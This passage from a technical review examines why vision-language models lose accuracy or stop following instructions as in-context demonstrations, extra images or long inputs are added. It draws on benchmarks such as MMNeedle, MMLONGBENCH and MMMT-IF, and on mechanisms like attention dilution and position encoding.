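The models that did learn needed several demonstrations. With remapped labels on CIFAR-4, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy was only 0.31 after two demonstrations, then rose to 0.57 at $K = 4$, 0.72 at $K = 8$ and 0.80 at $K = 16$. Part of the delay is unavoidable, because two demonstrations can explain at most two of the four words. But a perfect learner that knew the four possible words could reach 0.75 after two demonstrations by guessing between the remaining two words, so Qwen2-VL-7B was slow to use the first two demonstrations.

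The same division mostly holds on the other two tasks, but the size of the loss varies a lot. Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 0.20 on shapes and 0.56 on clothing. The two models with reported results at $K = 64$ did not regain the lost accuracy with more demonstrations. Qwen2-VL-2B was at 0.38 on CIFAR-4, and LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B had fallen to 0.00. By contrast, GPT-4o's V-shaped curves often climbed back above their starting points.

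Rostami also compared Qwen2-VL-2B with Qwen2-VL-7B on open questions about pictures. On VQAv2, a general test, the smaller model fell from 0.70 to 0.62 at $K = 16$, while the larger one moved from 0.72 to 0.74. The smaller model also fell on TextVQA, from 0.15 to 0.11, but this drop is no bigger than the largest error margin Rostami reports for these tests. On ScienceQA both models improved, from 0.18 to 0.29 and from 0.21 to about 0.38. Rostami attributes this to the demonstrations showing the models how to answer a multiple-choice question. The starting scores support this explanation, since random guessing among a few options would usually do better.

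### Wrong labels and missing labels

The models that lost accuracy did so in two ways. In the first, Qwen2-VL-2B kept producing permitted labels but more often chose the wrong one. Its accuracy on CIFAR-4 fell from 0.94 to 0.43 at the first demonstration, recovered to 0.61 at $K = 2$, and then fell again, ending at $K = 64$ only 0.05 below its level after one demonstration. Rostami finds the same early loss in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B. Averaged over the three tasks, the first demonstration accounts for 86 to 100% of the total loss in these models.

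Copying the most recent label can explain the drop at $K = 1$, where the copy rate was 0.83. Rostami extends this explanation to the whole curve, but it fits the later points less well. From $K = 2$ on, the copy rate was between about 0.35 and 0.42. At $K = 16$, 56% of the answers were wrong, so even if every copied label was wrong, at least a quarter of the mistakes were not copies of the most recent label. The share is probably higher, because some copied labels would have been correct by luck. In the other mistakes, the model may have repeated earlier labels, favoured one class or become worse at recognising the pictures.

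LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B and SmolVLM-500M lost accuracy mainly because they stopped giving permitted labels. The share of malformed answers reached 90 to 98%, which is how accuracy could fall so far below chance.

According to Rostami, the SmolVLM models' performance barely fell with the first demonstration and then declined gradually as the input grew. SmolVLM-500M still answered 40% of the queries correctly at $K = 4$, so at most 60% of its output can have been malformed at that point, and the surge in malformed output must have come later.

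The paper gives two accounts of SmolVLM-2B that seem to conflict. The table of regimes lists it as resistant, with perfect accuracy on shapes and small losses elsewhere, but the discussion of timing describes an accuracy crash and a surge in malformed output. Both could be true if the crash came after $K = 8$, where the table presumably stops for this model, in which case "resistant" means only that the model had not failed by that point.

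Rostami describes the prompts but does not give the wording of the written instruction. When the labels were remapped, models with no demonstrations still often scored around 0.25, and a model could hardly produce a word like "blorp" unless the prompt listed it. So the prompt probably named the four options, and a model that wrote something else was ignoring that list as well as the demonstrations.

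### The fall in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Rostami also tested four commercial models on CIFAR-4, with up to eight demonstrations. Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 maintained their performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 0.88 with no demonstrations to 0.12 at $K = 4$ and then partly recovered. Its score on the shapes task stayed perfect.

Sonnet 4.5's fall of 0.76 is the most surprising result in the study and one of the least secure. The curves with true labels come from a single seed and 24 to 40 queries, so an accuracy of 0.12 means between three and five correct answers. The fall is much too large to be sampling noise, but it could come from the way Rostami ran or scored the test. Rostami gave the commercial models the stricter one-word prompt only in the tests with remapped labels, so Sonnet 4.5 could have answered with descriptions here. Any description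 in which the scorer found no label would count as wrong. The malformed fraction for this model would show whether this happened, but the paper reports it only for open models.

With remapped labels, all four commercial models improved, reaching between 0.50 and 0.89 at $K = 8$. Rostami concludes that Sonnet 4.5 can learn an arbitrary rule even as it gets worse with familiar names. That would put it in a fourth group, models that both collapse and learn, which the three regimes don't include. But the test Sonnet 4.5 passed and the one it failed used different prompts as well as different labels, so the prompt could explain some of the difference.

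### How solid are the groups?

Rostami is the study's only author, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The small number of queries matters most for models near the line between two groups.

The clearest problem is that LLaVA-OneVision-7B counts as resistant after losing 0.29 on CIFAR-4, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B counts as prone to collapse after losing 0.28. Rostami's rule is that a loss counts as collapse if it is larger than the variation between seeds. LLaVA-OneVision-7B almost certainly meets that rule, and Qwen2-VL-7B, which lost 0.17, may meet it too. According to the text, eight of the 11 models collapse on CIFAR-4, but the table lists seven as prone to collapse. The table has results on all three tasks for only eight models, so the other three are classified on CIFAR-4 alone.

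Rostami argues that susceptibility depends on the "alignment recipe", the later training that teaches a model to follow prompts, and not on the number of parameters. No experiment varies the recipe. The data include four pairs of models from the same family, and the smaller one lost more on CIFAR-4 every time:

| Family | Smaller model's loss | Larger model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (2B, 7B) | 0.50 | 0.17 |
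| Qwen2.5-VL (3B, 7B) | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (0.5B, 7B) | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| SmolVLM (500M, 2B) | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Rostami describes the Qwen2-VL pair as sharing a training recipe and differing only in scale, which makes it evidence for an effect of size. But size is a poor guide across families. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the largest model in the panel, fell to chance, while the performance of the much smaller SmolVLM-2B barely changed. Both size and training probably matter.

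Earlier work supports some of the results for particular models. Jiang and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-11B-Vision did not benefit from demonstrations. Zong and colleagues compared three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision and found that the 0.5B and 7B versions fell below chance on two tasks as demonstrations were added, while the 72B version improved. VL-Rethinker-7B, which held steady in Huang and colleagues' test, is derived from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the most stable model Rostami tested. These studies used different tasks, so they don't confirm the size of the collapse, but they make it less likely that the ordering of the models is a coincidence.

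### Newer and larger models

Most of Rostami's open models date from 2024 or earlier. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best evidence on newer ones. It uses pictures with something unexpected in them, such as a peacock with three legs. When the question is how many legs are visible, models often output "2", which is right for peacocks in general but wrong for the picture. The demonstrations pair pictures of other animals with the correct leg count for each picture. The other four tasks concern colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces and the position of one object relative to another.

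They tested five model families at about 30 billion parameters, with ten different sets of demonstrations for each task and number of shots. All five improved at $K = 16$:

| Model | $K = 0$ | $K = 16$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1% | 74.5% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 75.2% | 86.6% |

These averages cover both edited and ordinary pictures. Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy rose by 15 points on the edited pictures and fell by 1.6 points on the ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the demonstrations did more than show the answer format, because a better format would have helped on both kinds of picture. They seem to have made the model rely more on the picture and less on prior knowledge of what such pictures usually show. The drawback was clear in counting legs, where accuracy rose by 33 points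 on altered animals but fell by 7 points on normal ones.

Smaller versions gained less. On edited pictures of objects facing unusual directions, Qwen3-VL 8B fell by 11.5 points at $K = 16$, while the 32B version rose by 21. Shuffling the demonstrated labels made little difference to the small models, so they probably made little use of what the demonstrations showed. But they did not collapse. On ordinary pictures, which are the closest match to Rostami's tasks because the true label is also the expected one, Qwen3-VL 4B lost at most about 6 points on any of the five tasks and gained on three. A small model can therefore be given 16 demonstrations without losing its existing abilities.

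These results also cast doubt on part of Rostami's interpretation, that collapse happens when demonstrations have to override the model's prior associations. In the CIFAR-4 test with true labels, the demonstrations agree with those associations, since they label a cat "cat". In the test by Wang, Wu and colleagues, many demonstrations contradict the model's prior associations, yet large models improve.

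*QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) found a wider gap between models when it tested 18 of them on plots that engineers use to tune quantum computers. In the diagnosis task, the model sees one labelled plot for each possible outcome, usually two to seven in total, and must identify which outcome a new plot shows. Commercial models improved greatly with these examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 71.2 to 89.8 points on diagnosis, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 65.5 to 84.7 on a written analysis of the plots. Gemma 4, an open model that also gained in the peacock study, improved too, but many other open models did worse with examples than without them.

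That last result shows that the problem persists in open models tested in 2026 and can appear with only a handful of examples. However, these plots are much harder to read than an everyday photograph, and the background text already describes a successful measurement, so a model that has trouble comparing several plots may do better with the description alone.

Even models that learn from demonstrations may gain little from additional ones. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) reports only modest gains for Qwen2.5-VL-7B between one and four demonstrations on an odd-one-out task. In one case, the demonstrations named the shape that differed from the rest. The model correctly inferred that it should name a shape, but it answered "triangle" when the odd one out was a square. By the definition used here, the model failed at the task but had not lost it.

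### Is it the length or the examples?

Adding the first demonstration halved Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy, though it lengthened the input by only about 18 image tokens and a short piece of text. That increase is too small for length to explain the drop, so something about having an example in the input caused it. Rostami draws the same conclusion about this model.

Rostami's figure of more than 100,000 tokens at $K = 64$ is doubtful for Qwen2-VL-2B but more believable for LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, the other model with a reported score at that $K$. The 7B version of LLaVA-OneVision used about 2,600 tokens per demonstration in *Parallel In-context Learning for Large Vision Language Models* (2026), though the pictures may have been larger.

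The same experiment shows that a very long input does not have to lower accuracy. It used a task that the model can learn only from demonstrations:

| $K$ | Input length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,557 | 0.0% |
| 8 | 23,318 | 56.9% |
| 16 | 44,027 | 58.2% |
| 32 | 84,959 | 58.9% |

Going from 8 to 32 demonstrations added more than 60,000 tokens and raised the score by 2 points. The extra examples were a poor use of space but did no visible harm. The same model lost 0.29 on CIFAR-4 with far fewer demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues found something similar when they put up to 50 queries into one request to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which added dozens of unlabelled pictures. With a suitable number of queries, the model lost little or no accuracy.

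Length is a better explanation when the input approaches a model's limits. LLaVA-1.5-7B's output broke down beyond $K = 4$. If the model uses as many tokens per image as LLaVA-Next and has the same window, eight demonstrations would not fit. In Zong and colleagues' tests, InternLM-XComposer2 did well with a few demonstrations but declined quickly as the number approached 64. It uses 64 tokens per image, so the images alone in 64 demonstrations fill its 4,096-token window. It was trained on inputs half that long.

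Extending a model's context window solves only part of the problem. Zong and colleagues used SelfExtend to lengthen the windows of LLaVA-Next-7B and VILA-7B from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens without further training. LLaVA-Next-7B's peak accuracy with invented names rose from 37% to 51%, so the short window had been limiting its accuracy on that task. On reading highlighted text, adding demonstrations reduced its accuracy as much as before.

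The gradual decline of the SmolVLM models falls in between. Rostami reports that SmolVLM cannot fit 64 demonstrations into its 16,000-token window, which implies that each one takes about 250 tokens or more, many times what Qwen2-VL-2B needs for the same picture. Length could plausibly contribute to the decline, but each added demonstration also brought another label and another picture that the model could mistake for the query. Rostami did not test the models with unlabelled pictures in place of some of the demonstrations, so we can't tell from the data which of these caused the decline.

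## What happens when the instruction is far away?

Pictures without labels can also lower accuracy, although they give a model no answer to copy. Sharma, Saxon and Wang (*Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks*, 2024) took questions about a single picture and surrounded that picture with up to 35 unrelated ones. They tested nine models, including GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and most of them quickly got worse as unrelated pictures were added.

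In a test like this, the question stays the same and only the material to search through grows. A wrong answer may mean that the model lost the question or that it never found the right picture. Most benchmarks for long inputs measure searching more directly than instruction following, so their scores need careful interpretation.

### Unrelated pictures around one question

One question is which cartoon character is on a decorated cake. LoCoVQA, the program Sharma and colleagues wrote to build the test, adds other pictures from the same dataset. A second cake would make the question ambiguous, so they had GPT-4 list the five main things in each picture and treated a question as potentially ambiguous if the lists overlapped. The model receives the pictures either one after another or pasted together in a grid.

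On many tasks, accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of pictures $n$:

$$A(n) \approx A(1) - b \log_2 n.$$

The score falls by the same number of points, $b$, each time the number of pictures doubles. A model therefore loses as many points going from one picture to six as from six to 36. All the models followed this pattern on OK-VQA, the general-knowledge dataset, and most followed it on four of six sets of multiple-choice questions.

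The curve had the same shape in both layouts. Poor resolution could explain a fall in the grids, since each picture in a grid of 36 is small and some models shrink large images further, but it can't explain a similar fall when the pictures are given separately.

Some of the lost accuracy was unrelated to searching. Several models scored below random guessing on the multiple-choice questions, and Sharma and colleagues attribute this to refusals, which counted as wrong answers and were especially common in the commercial models.

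They also ran a simpler test in which the model had to read one coloured handwritten digit hidden among photographs. When the pictures came in sequence, GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash did slightly better if the digit came early, while Mantis, an open model trained on inputs with several images, did better if it came late. In the grids, no position had a consistent advantage.

### Finding one picture among hundreds

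*Multimodal Needle in a Haystack* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces MMNeedle, a benchmark that makes it easier to tell a failed search from a lost instruction. The model gets a caption, such as one about a woman carrying a kite on a beach, and up to ten images, each stitched together from as many as 64 smaller photographs. It has to find the photograph that matches the caption and answer only with "index, row, column", where the index says which of the large images contains the photograph. If no photograph matches, the correct answer is "-1".

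GPT-4o was the best model overall. These are its results with ten images:

| Photographs per image | Photographs in total | Right image | Right image, row and column | Exact location by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 97.0% | 97.0% | 10% |
| 4 | 40 | 87.2% | 81.8% | 2.5% |
| 16 | 160 | 45.0% | 26.9% | 0.6% |
| 64 | 640 | 17.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

GPT-4o probably retained the instruction despite the fall from 97% to 1%. The evidence comes from the single-image version of the test, where the index must be 1, so any output that is neither "-1" nor an address in image 1 breaks the format. GPT-4o produced no such outputs at any grid size. It kept giving addresses in the required form, but its accuracy on the exact location fell from 94.6% with four photographs to 19.0% with 64.

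Some of the open models failed in a different way. By the same calculation, about half of mPLUG-Owl-v2's outputs broke the format even with a single image. LLaVA-Llama-3 followed the format with one image but not with ten. It gave the correct index 93.7% of the time for a single image containing four photographs. With ten ordinary photographs it was right only 0.2% of the time, far below the 10% expected from guessing at random. One of its outputs was a row of equals signs. This is good evidence that the model lost the instruction, although the cause may simply be that it had little training on several images at once.

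Small pictures are another source of error. Wang, Shi and colleagues found that people and models had trouble recognising these photographs below 256 pixels across. Claude 3 accepted images up to 1,092 pixels wide, so each photograph in an eight-by-eight grid shrank to about 136 pixels. Claude 3 Opus scored close to zero on those grids, but that score is very weak evidence of how well it remembers instructions.

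The inputs with no matching photograph are harder to interpret. The table shows how often four models answered "-1" with 640 photographs in the input:

| Model | "-1" when the photograph was present | "-1" when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 11.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 81.9% | 87.1% |

The two figures are close in every row, so the photograph's presence made little difference to the output. Wang, Shi and colleagues describe GPT-4o's behaviour as hallucination. A more likely explanation than forgetting the rule about "-1" is that none of these models could search 640 photographs, and that they differed in what they answered when they found nothing. GPT-4o applied the rule correctly 89.4% of the time with ten whole photographs.

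### Five kinds of task at five lengths

*MMLONGBENCH* covers a wider range of inputs than either of these tests. Wang, Yu and colleagues evaluated 46 models on 16 datasets, usually with 100 items from each, at the five fixed lengths from 8K to 128K tokens. What fills the extra length depends on the task:

| Task type | What the model does | What makes the input longer |
|---|---|---|
| Visual retrieval | Answers a question about a person, building or other entity in one picture | More Wikipedia passages |
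| Needle search | Finds a picture in an album, or finds, counts or reasons about items planted in web pages | More pictures and text |
| Many-shot classification | Sorts cars, foods, scenes or species under numbers instead of names | More demonstrations |
| Summarisation | Summarises government reports or lawsuits from images of the pages | More of the document |
| Document questions | Answers questions about reports and slide decks | More pages around those with the answer |

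The input lengths assume that the model merges each group of four image patches into one token, so they don't apply to models that skip this step. The 128K-token classification input would be about 3.6 million tokens in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which is one reason Wang, Yu and colleagues left that model out.

These are the average scores for eight of the models. The last column leaves out summarisation, for a reason explained below.

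| Model | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Change from 8K to 128K without summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 77.2 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 70.4 | 69.7 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 62.9 | −14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.8 | 63.7 | 63.2 | 60.3 | 59.6 | −9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.2 | 63.0 | 61.5 | 57.4 | 51.9 | −19 |
| Gemma3-27B | 60.4 | 59.3 | 57.2 | 55.0 | 51.2 | −16 |
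| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.2 | 64.2 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 48.7 | −23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.4 | 55.9 | 51.5 | 43.4 | 38.1 | −28 |
| Ovis2-8B | 58.0 | 45.8 | 36.4 | 31.3 | 23.8 | −44 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall gain on longer inputs comes entirely from summarisation. The reference summaries cover the entire document, but the 8K input contains only its first two or three pages. A model given more pages can cover more of the reference, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on this task rose from 32.0 to 65.3. On the other four tasks it lost about 4 points on average, a much smaller loss than any other model in the table had.

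Classification has the opposite problem. An 8K input holds only 25 to 37 pictures on average, so it can't show all 50 classes, and the model has fewer to choose from than in a longer input. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 95.6% at 8K to 46.2% at 128K. Some of that drop must come from having more classes to choose from, on top of any effect of length or of the demonstrations themselves.

Even at a fixed length, the score depends heavily on what the model has to look for. At 128K tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro retrieved about 96% of the items planted in web pages. It scored 62.7% when it had to find an object in an album of the same length, a task on which guessing gives 50%. The album contained about 368 pictures, and the web pages contained about 60.

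Reasoning before answering seems to help. The version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that reasons first averaged 68.5 at 128K, compared with 59.6 for the ordinary version. Most of the gain was in summarisation and document questions.

### What goes wrong in the longest inputs

Wang, Yu and colleagues looked for the source of the errors by making parts of the task easier. In one experiment, they replaced the picture of a person or building with its name. They also gave the same text to the Qwen language models that can't see images. These are the scores at 128K tokens:

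| Vision-language model | With the picture | With the name instead | Text-only counterpart with the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5 | 33.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.2 | 75.8 | 82.3 |
| Gemma3-27B | 61.3 | 87.7 | Not tested |

Gemma3-27B gained 26 points without any change to the question or the passages. Much of its difficulty was in connecting the picture to the right passage, and it had not lost the question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead had trouble with long text. On an input with no picture, it scored less than half as much as its text-only counterpart. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that training a model on images can reduce its ability to handle long text.

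The results on document questions suggest that the model has trouble reading page images. When the answer was in plain text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 11.3 at 128K tokens from images of the pages and 47.6 from text extracted from the same documents. The comparison uses perhaps a quarter of the 100 sampled questions, but a 36-point gap is probably too large to be chance. Reading may not be the only cause, though. Each page image takes about 2,300 tokens and a page of plain text usually takes far fewer, so extracting the text also shortened the input.

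The scores of a few small models collapsed in a way that is difficult to explain as a failure to find the answer passage. With that passage at the very end of the context, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.45 on one set of visual retrieval questions at 64K tokens and 0.05 at 128K. Ovis2-4B fell from 0.58 to 0.07. Both had trained on inputs of at most 32K tokens. Their outputs may no longer have addressed the question, but confirming this would require reading them. Exceeding the training length doesn't always have this effect, since Ovis2-2B had the same limit and still scored 0.43 at 128K.

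The summarisation scores include a more direct measure of broken output. GPT-4o judges fluency, giving 0 to incoherent, incomplete or repetitive text and 1 to everything else. The benchmark then multiplies fluency by a content score, so a summary that keeps repeating one sentence and a fluent summary that covers nothing in the document both get zero. Separate fluency figures would show how often models stopped writing usable text as the document grew.

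### Does one long-input test predict another?

Wang, Yu and colleagues compared how the 46 models ranked on each type of task at 128K tokens. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the models rank in the same order on two types of task and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Across pairs of the five task types, the correlation ranged from 0.75 (needle search and classification) to 0.92 (needle search and visual retrieval).

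They call the correlations weak and conclude that no single task can stand in for the rest. A correlation of 0.8 is high by most standards, but the 46 models range from under a billion parameters to the best commercial systems of early 2025, and almost any test would put those in roughly the same order. The correlation is less informative about two models of similar quality. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-32B beat InternVL3-38B on visual retrieval but lost to it on needle search.

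The album tests are an exception. Their correlations with the other task types range from 0.00 to 0.45, because most models scored near chance and their ranking was mostly noise.

Wang, Yu and colleagues recommend document questions as the best single measure. Document questions have an average correlation of 0.844 with the other types, but visual retrieval has 0.841, and the difference is too small to settle the choice. Classification has the lowest average correlation, at 0.810. A developer who wants to know whether a model can use hundreds of demonstrations should test that directly.

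The newest models in this comparison are Gemini 2.5 previews from March and April 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to how well later models perform. The measurement problems, such as the changing number of classes, would affect later models too.

### Where the answer is in the input

Earlier research on text-only language models had found that they often miss information in the middle of a long input. To see whether this happens with pictures too, Wang, Yu and colleagues put the passage with the answer at six different depths. These are scores on questions about a pictured entity, at 128K tokens:

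| Model | Passage at the start | Average of four middle positions | Passage at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Ovis2-8B | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The passage's position made almost no difference to the two commercial models. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Ovis2-8B did much better with the passage at the end, and InternVL3-8B did better with it at the start. Each position has about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gaps of 20 points or more are probably real.

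This experiment moved only the fact, not the instruction. If models retrieve both in the same way, the results suggest putting the instruction last for the Qwen and Ovis models and first for InternVL3-8B. But a model may treat an instruction quite differently from a sentence in an encyclopaedia article, particularly since developers train models to respond to instructions.

### Rules given early and needed late

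The *MMMT-IF* dialogues come closer to testing distant instructions because they scatter up to six lasting format rules among questions about pictures. Epstein and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet together followed 81% of the applicable rules at turn 1 and 64% at turn 20.

The score seems to have fallen early and then levelled off, rather than declining steadily as the instructions got older. The average over all turns was 63%, about the same as at turn 20. Since the models did much better at the first turn, they must have scored 64% or lower for much of the middle of the dialogue. The number of rules explains this pattern better than distance does, because most dialogues have all six rules by turn 10, while distance keeps growing until the end. The evidence is not strong, because only some of the 71 dialogues last 20 turns and those may differ from the rest.

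The scores by number of rules support the same reading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the rule every time when there was one, but followed 74% of the rules when there were six. Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 68% to 40% with the same increase.

Yet when Epstein and colleagues repeated all the rules at the end of the input, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.74, GPT-4o 0.86 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.97, slightly above the human average of 0.94. The difficulty seems to come from collecting six rules from six different places, since having six rules does not by itself make the task too hard. That would also explain why the score levelled off once all the rules had been given.

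Repeating the rules did not make the models reliable. With the rules repeated, all four of a model's answers followed every rule in 43% of turns on average, up from 16%. In the other 57%, at least one of the four answers still broke a rule written directly above it.

One reason to be careful in applying these results to long visual inputs is that all the pictures come at the start of the dialogue. Only text, mostly earlier questions and the model's own replies, separates a rule from the answer it applies to, so the dialogues don't show what happens when someone gives a rule and then sends 50 pictures.

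The model's replies also serve as examples. If a model fails at turn 5 to start every sentence with "S", that reply stays in the history as an example that breaks the rule. By turn 12 there may be several such examples and only one statement of the rule. Models that imitate demonstrations could well imitate their own mistakes too. Epstein and colleagues did not test this, but it would be easy to test by replacing the faulty replies with correct ones and changing nothing else.

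Their experiment also comes closest here to comparing layouts. Leaving the rules in their original places and repeating them at the end worked better than leaving them there without repeating them. The experiment does not show whether a single list at the start would have been enough, because putting six scattered rules into one list may help a model wherever the list is.

All three models date from mid-2024, and newer ones may do much better. The distinction between following a rule and finding it matters for any model, including when the rule is a safety limit.

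### Video and agents

Videos and agent histories produce long sequences of pictures that are much more alike than those in these benchmarks. At one frame per second, a video of about six minutes has as many frames as the longest *MMLONGBENCH* album has pictures. Neighbouring frames may be almost identical, and the question may be about a difference between them.

Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro could find a phrase hidden in a long video. Wang, Shi and colleagues object that the demonstration used a single example, which is not enough to estimate a success rate. A hidden phrase is also easier to recognise than an ordinary event that matters only because of the question.

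An agent that works on a computer collects a screenshot at almost every step. Under the Qwen2-VL formula, a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes

$$\frac{1920 \times 1080}{14 \times 14 \times 4} \approx 2645$$

tokens, so 49 screenshots nearly fill a window of 128K tokens. A task of 50 steps would therefore reach the longest inputs in *MMLONGBENCH*, before counting any text.

The history of such a task combines several of the difficulties described above. The user's request and any rules come at the start, and the agent needs them until the end. Many screenshots show the same page before and after a click, and only the latest shows its present state. Sharma and colleagues screened out distractors that could be mistaken for the right picture, but an agent's history is full of them. An agent that clicks a button from an old screenshot may therefore understand its task but be using the wrong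 image.

None of these four benchmarks includes a history of this kind, so their scores don't measure how often an agent would lose its instruction. A test could use the same approach as *MMMT-IF* by recording an agent's work, stopping it at a late step, and comparing its next action with and without the original request repeated beside the latest screenshot. A second version could remove the old screenshots and keep the request where it was. If only repeating the request helped, the agent had probably lost the instruction. If removing the screenshots helped instead, the more likely causes would be similar old pictures or the length of the history.

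## Why do models lose the instruction?

A single cause is unlikely to explain all of these failures. Qwen2-VL-2B began copying labels after one short example, while other models failed only when the input neared their limit. The proposed causes range from how attention is calculated to the training data, and each fits some failures much better than others.

### A smaller share of attention

A language model draws on earlier tokens through attention. Each layer has several attention heads. A head gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If token $j$ has score $s_j$, its weight is

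$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

Because the total is fixed, every new token takes some weight from the others. Suppose the instruction has $m$ tokens that all score $s$, and the other $N$ tokens all score lower by $d$. The instruction's share of the attention is

$$\frac{m e^{s}}{m e^{s} + N e^{s-d}} = \frac{1}{1 + (N/m)\,e^{-d}}.$$

For an instruction of 50 tokens, this gives:

| Other tokens, $N$ | Share if $d = 5$ | Share if $d = 8$ |
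|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 0.60 |

$d$ has to rise by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, to keep the share constant while $N$ grows a hundredfold. A model might learn to make this increase if its training included long inputs, so dilution is a risk but not mathematically inevitable.

The formula describes one head with made-up scores. A real model has many heads, and some could score the instruction far above everything else. Tokens just after the instruction can also copy its content while the input is still short, and later tokens can then get it from them. The formula also gives the instruction the same share of attention wherever it appears. That can't be right for a model like Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which used a fact much more reliably when it was at the end of a long input than when it was in the middle.

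Dilution cannot explain why accuracy falls at the first example. If the query takes 30 tokens and one example adds 30 more, then with $d = 5$ the instruction's share drops only from 0.996 to 0.992. Yet Qwen2-VL-2B lost half its accuracy at that point.

Attention could still be involved if the new label draws it away from the instruction. If one label token scores 5 higher than each of the 50 instruction tokens, its term in the sum is $e^5 \approx 148$ times as large as each of theirs. The instruction's share is then only about 50/198, or 0.25, regardless of input length. This requires only a head that scores recent labels much higher than the instruction.

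There is some evidence for such a preference. *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (2024) found that multimodal models tend to copy the answer of the last example. Even when the examples resembled the query, the models did no better than a majority vote over the examples' answers, which does not use the query after the examples are chosen. Rostami mentions induction heads, a mechanism found in text-only language models that copies and completes repeated patterns. These could plausibly be the source of copied labels, but Rostami did not look for them in Qwen2-VL-2B.

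### Positions beyond the trained range

A model also needs information about the order of its tokens. Most models number the tokens and use these numbers to compute attention scores, so the score between two tokens depends partly on how far apart they are. The number usually rises by one for each token, whether it comes from text or a picture. An input longer than any in training therefore has position numbers that are new to the model.

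In *V2PE* (2025), Ge, Chen and colleagues tested whether the position numbering itself causes trouble. They trained InternVL2-2B, a small open model, on inputs of up to 32K tokens. In one version, the position number rose by 1 for each text token but could rise by less for each visual token. During training, they drew the step for each picture at random from 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256, so they could choose any of these steps at test time. Each test question was about one picture or page among many unrelated ones.

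| Step per visual token | 16K tokens | 32K | 40K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ordinary training | 63.0 | 56.1 | 38.3 | 30.6 |
| 1, variable training | 62.3 | 49.0 | 30.0 | 25.9 |
| 1/16, variable training | 62.9 | 55.6 | 51.2 | 42.5 |
| 1/256, variable training | 58.2 | 52.8 | 48.1 | 40.3 |

The ordinary model lost 7 points between 16K and 32K tokens, then another 18 between 32K and 40K, just past its training length. The last three rows are more informative because they use the same weights, pictures, text and questions, and differ only in the numbering. At 64K tokens, the numbering alone makes a difference of up to 17 points.

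On a harder task, finding a picture in an input of 256K tokens, changing the step from 1 to 1/256 raised the model's score from 1.5 to 56.9. Ge and colleagues suggest that the smaller step keeps the position numbers within the range the model was trained on. This is good evidence that unfamiliar positions can ruin a model's performance even when the input contains both the instruction and the answer.

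Position numbers are only part of the cause. Scores fell by 5 to 13 points between 16K and 32K tokens at every step size tested, even though every position number was within the trained range. Training on longer inputs also helped when the step size stayed the same. On the picture search at 256K tokens, with a step of 1/256, the version trained on inputs up to that length scored 95.7, while the version trained only up to 32K scored 56.9.

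Like other search tests, these don't show whether a model lost the question or failed to find the answer. The result is most relevant to models like Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Ovis2-4B, whose scores collapsed on inputs well beyond their training length. It doesn't apply to a short input with one demonstration.

### Examples read mainly as text

Demonstrations can mislead a model that reads the labels but makes little use of the pictures. Without the pictures, a series of correctly labelled animals is just a list of words, and the model can easily repeat the most recent one.

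dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, tested this by replacing the demonstration pictures with black ones. They gave seven open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters the task of captioning a photograph. Each demonstration was a similar photograph with a caption written by a person. The score measured how closely the wording of the model's caption matched human captions. In a further condition, they removed the demonstration pictures and kept only the captions.

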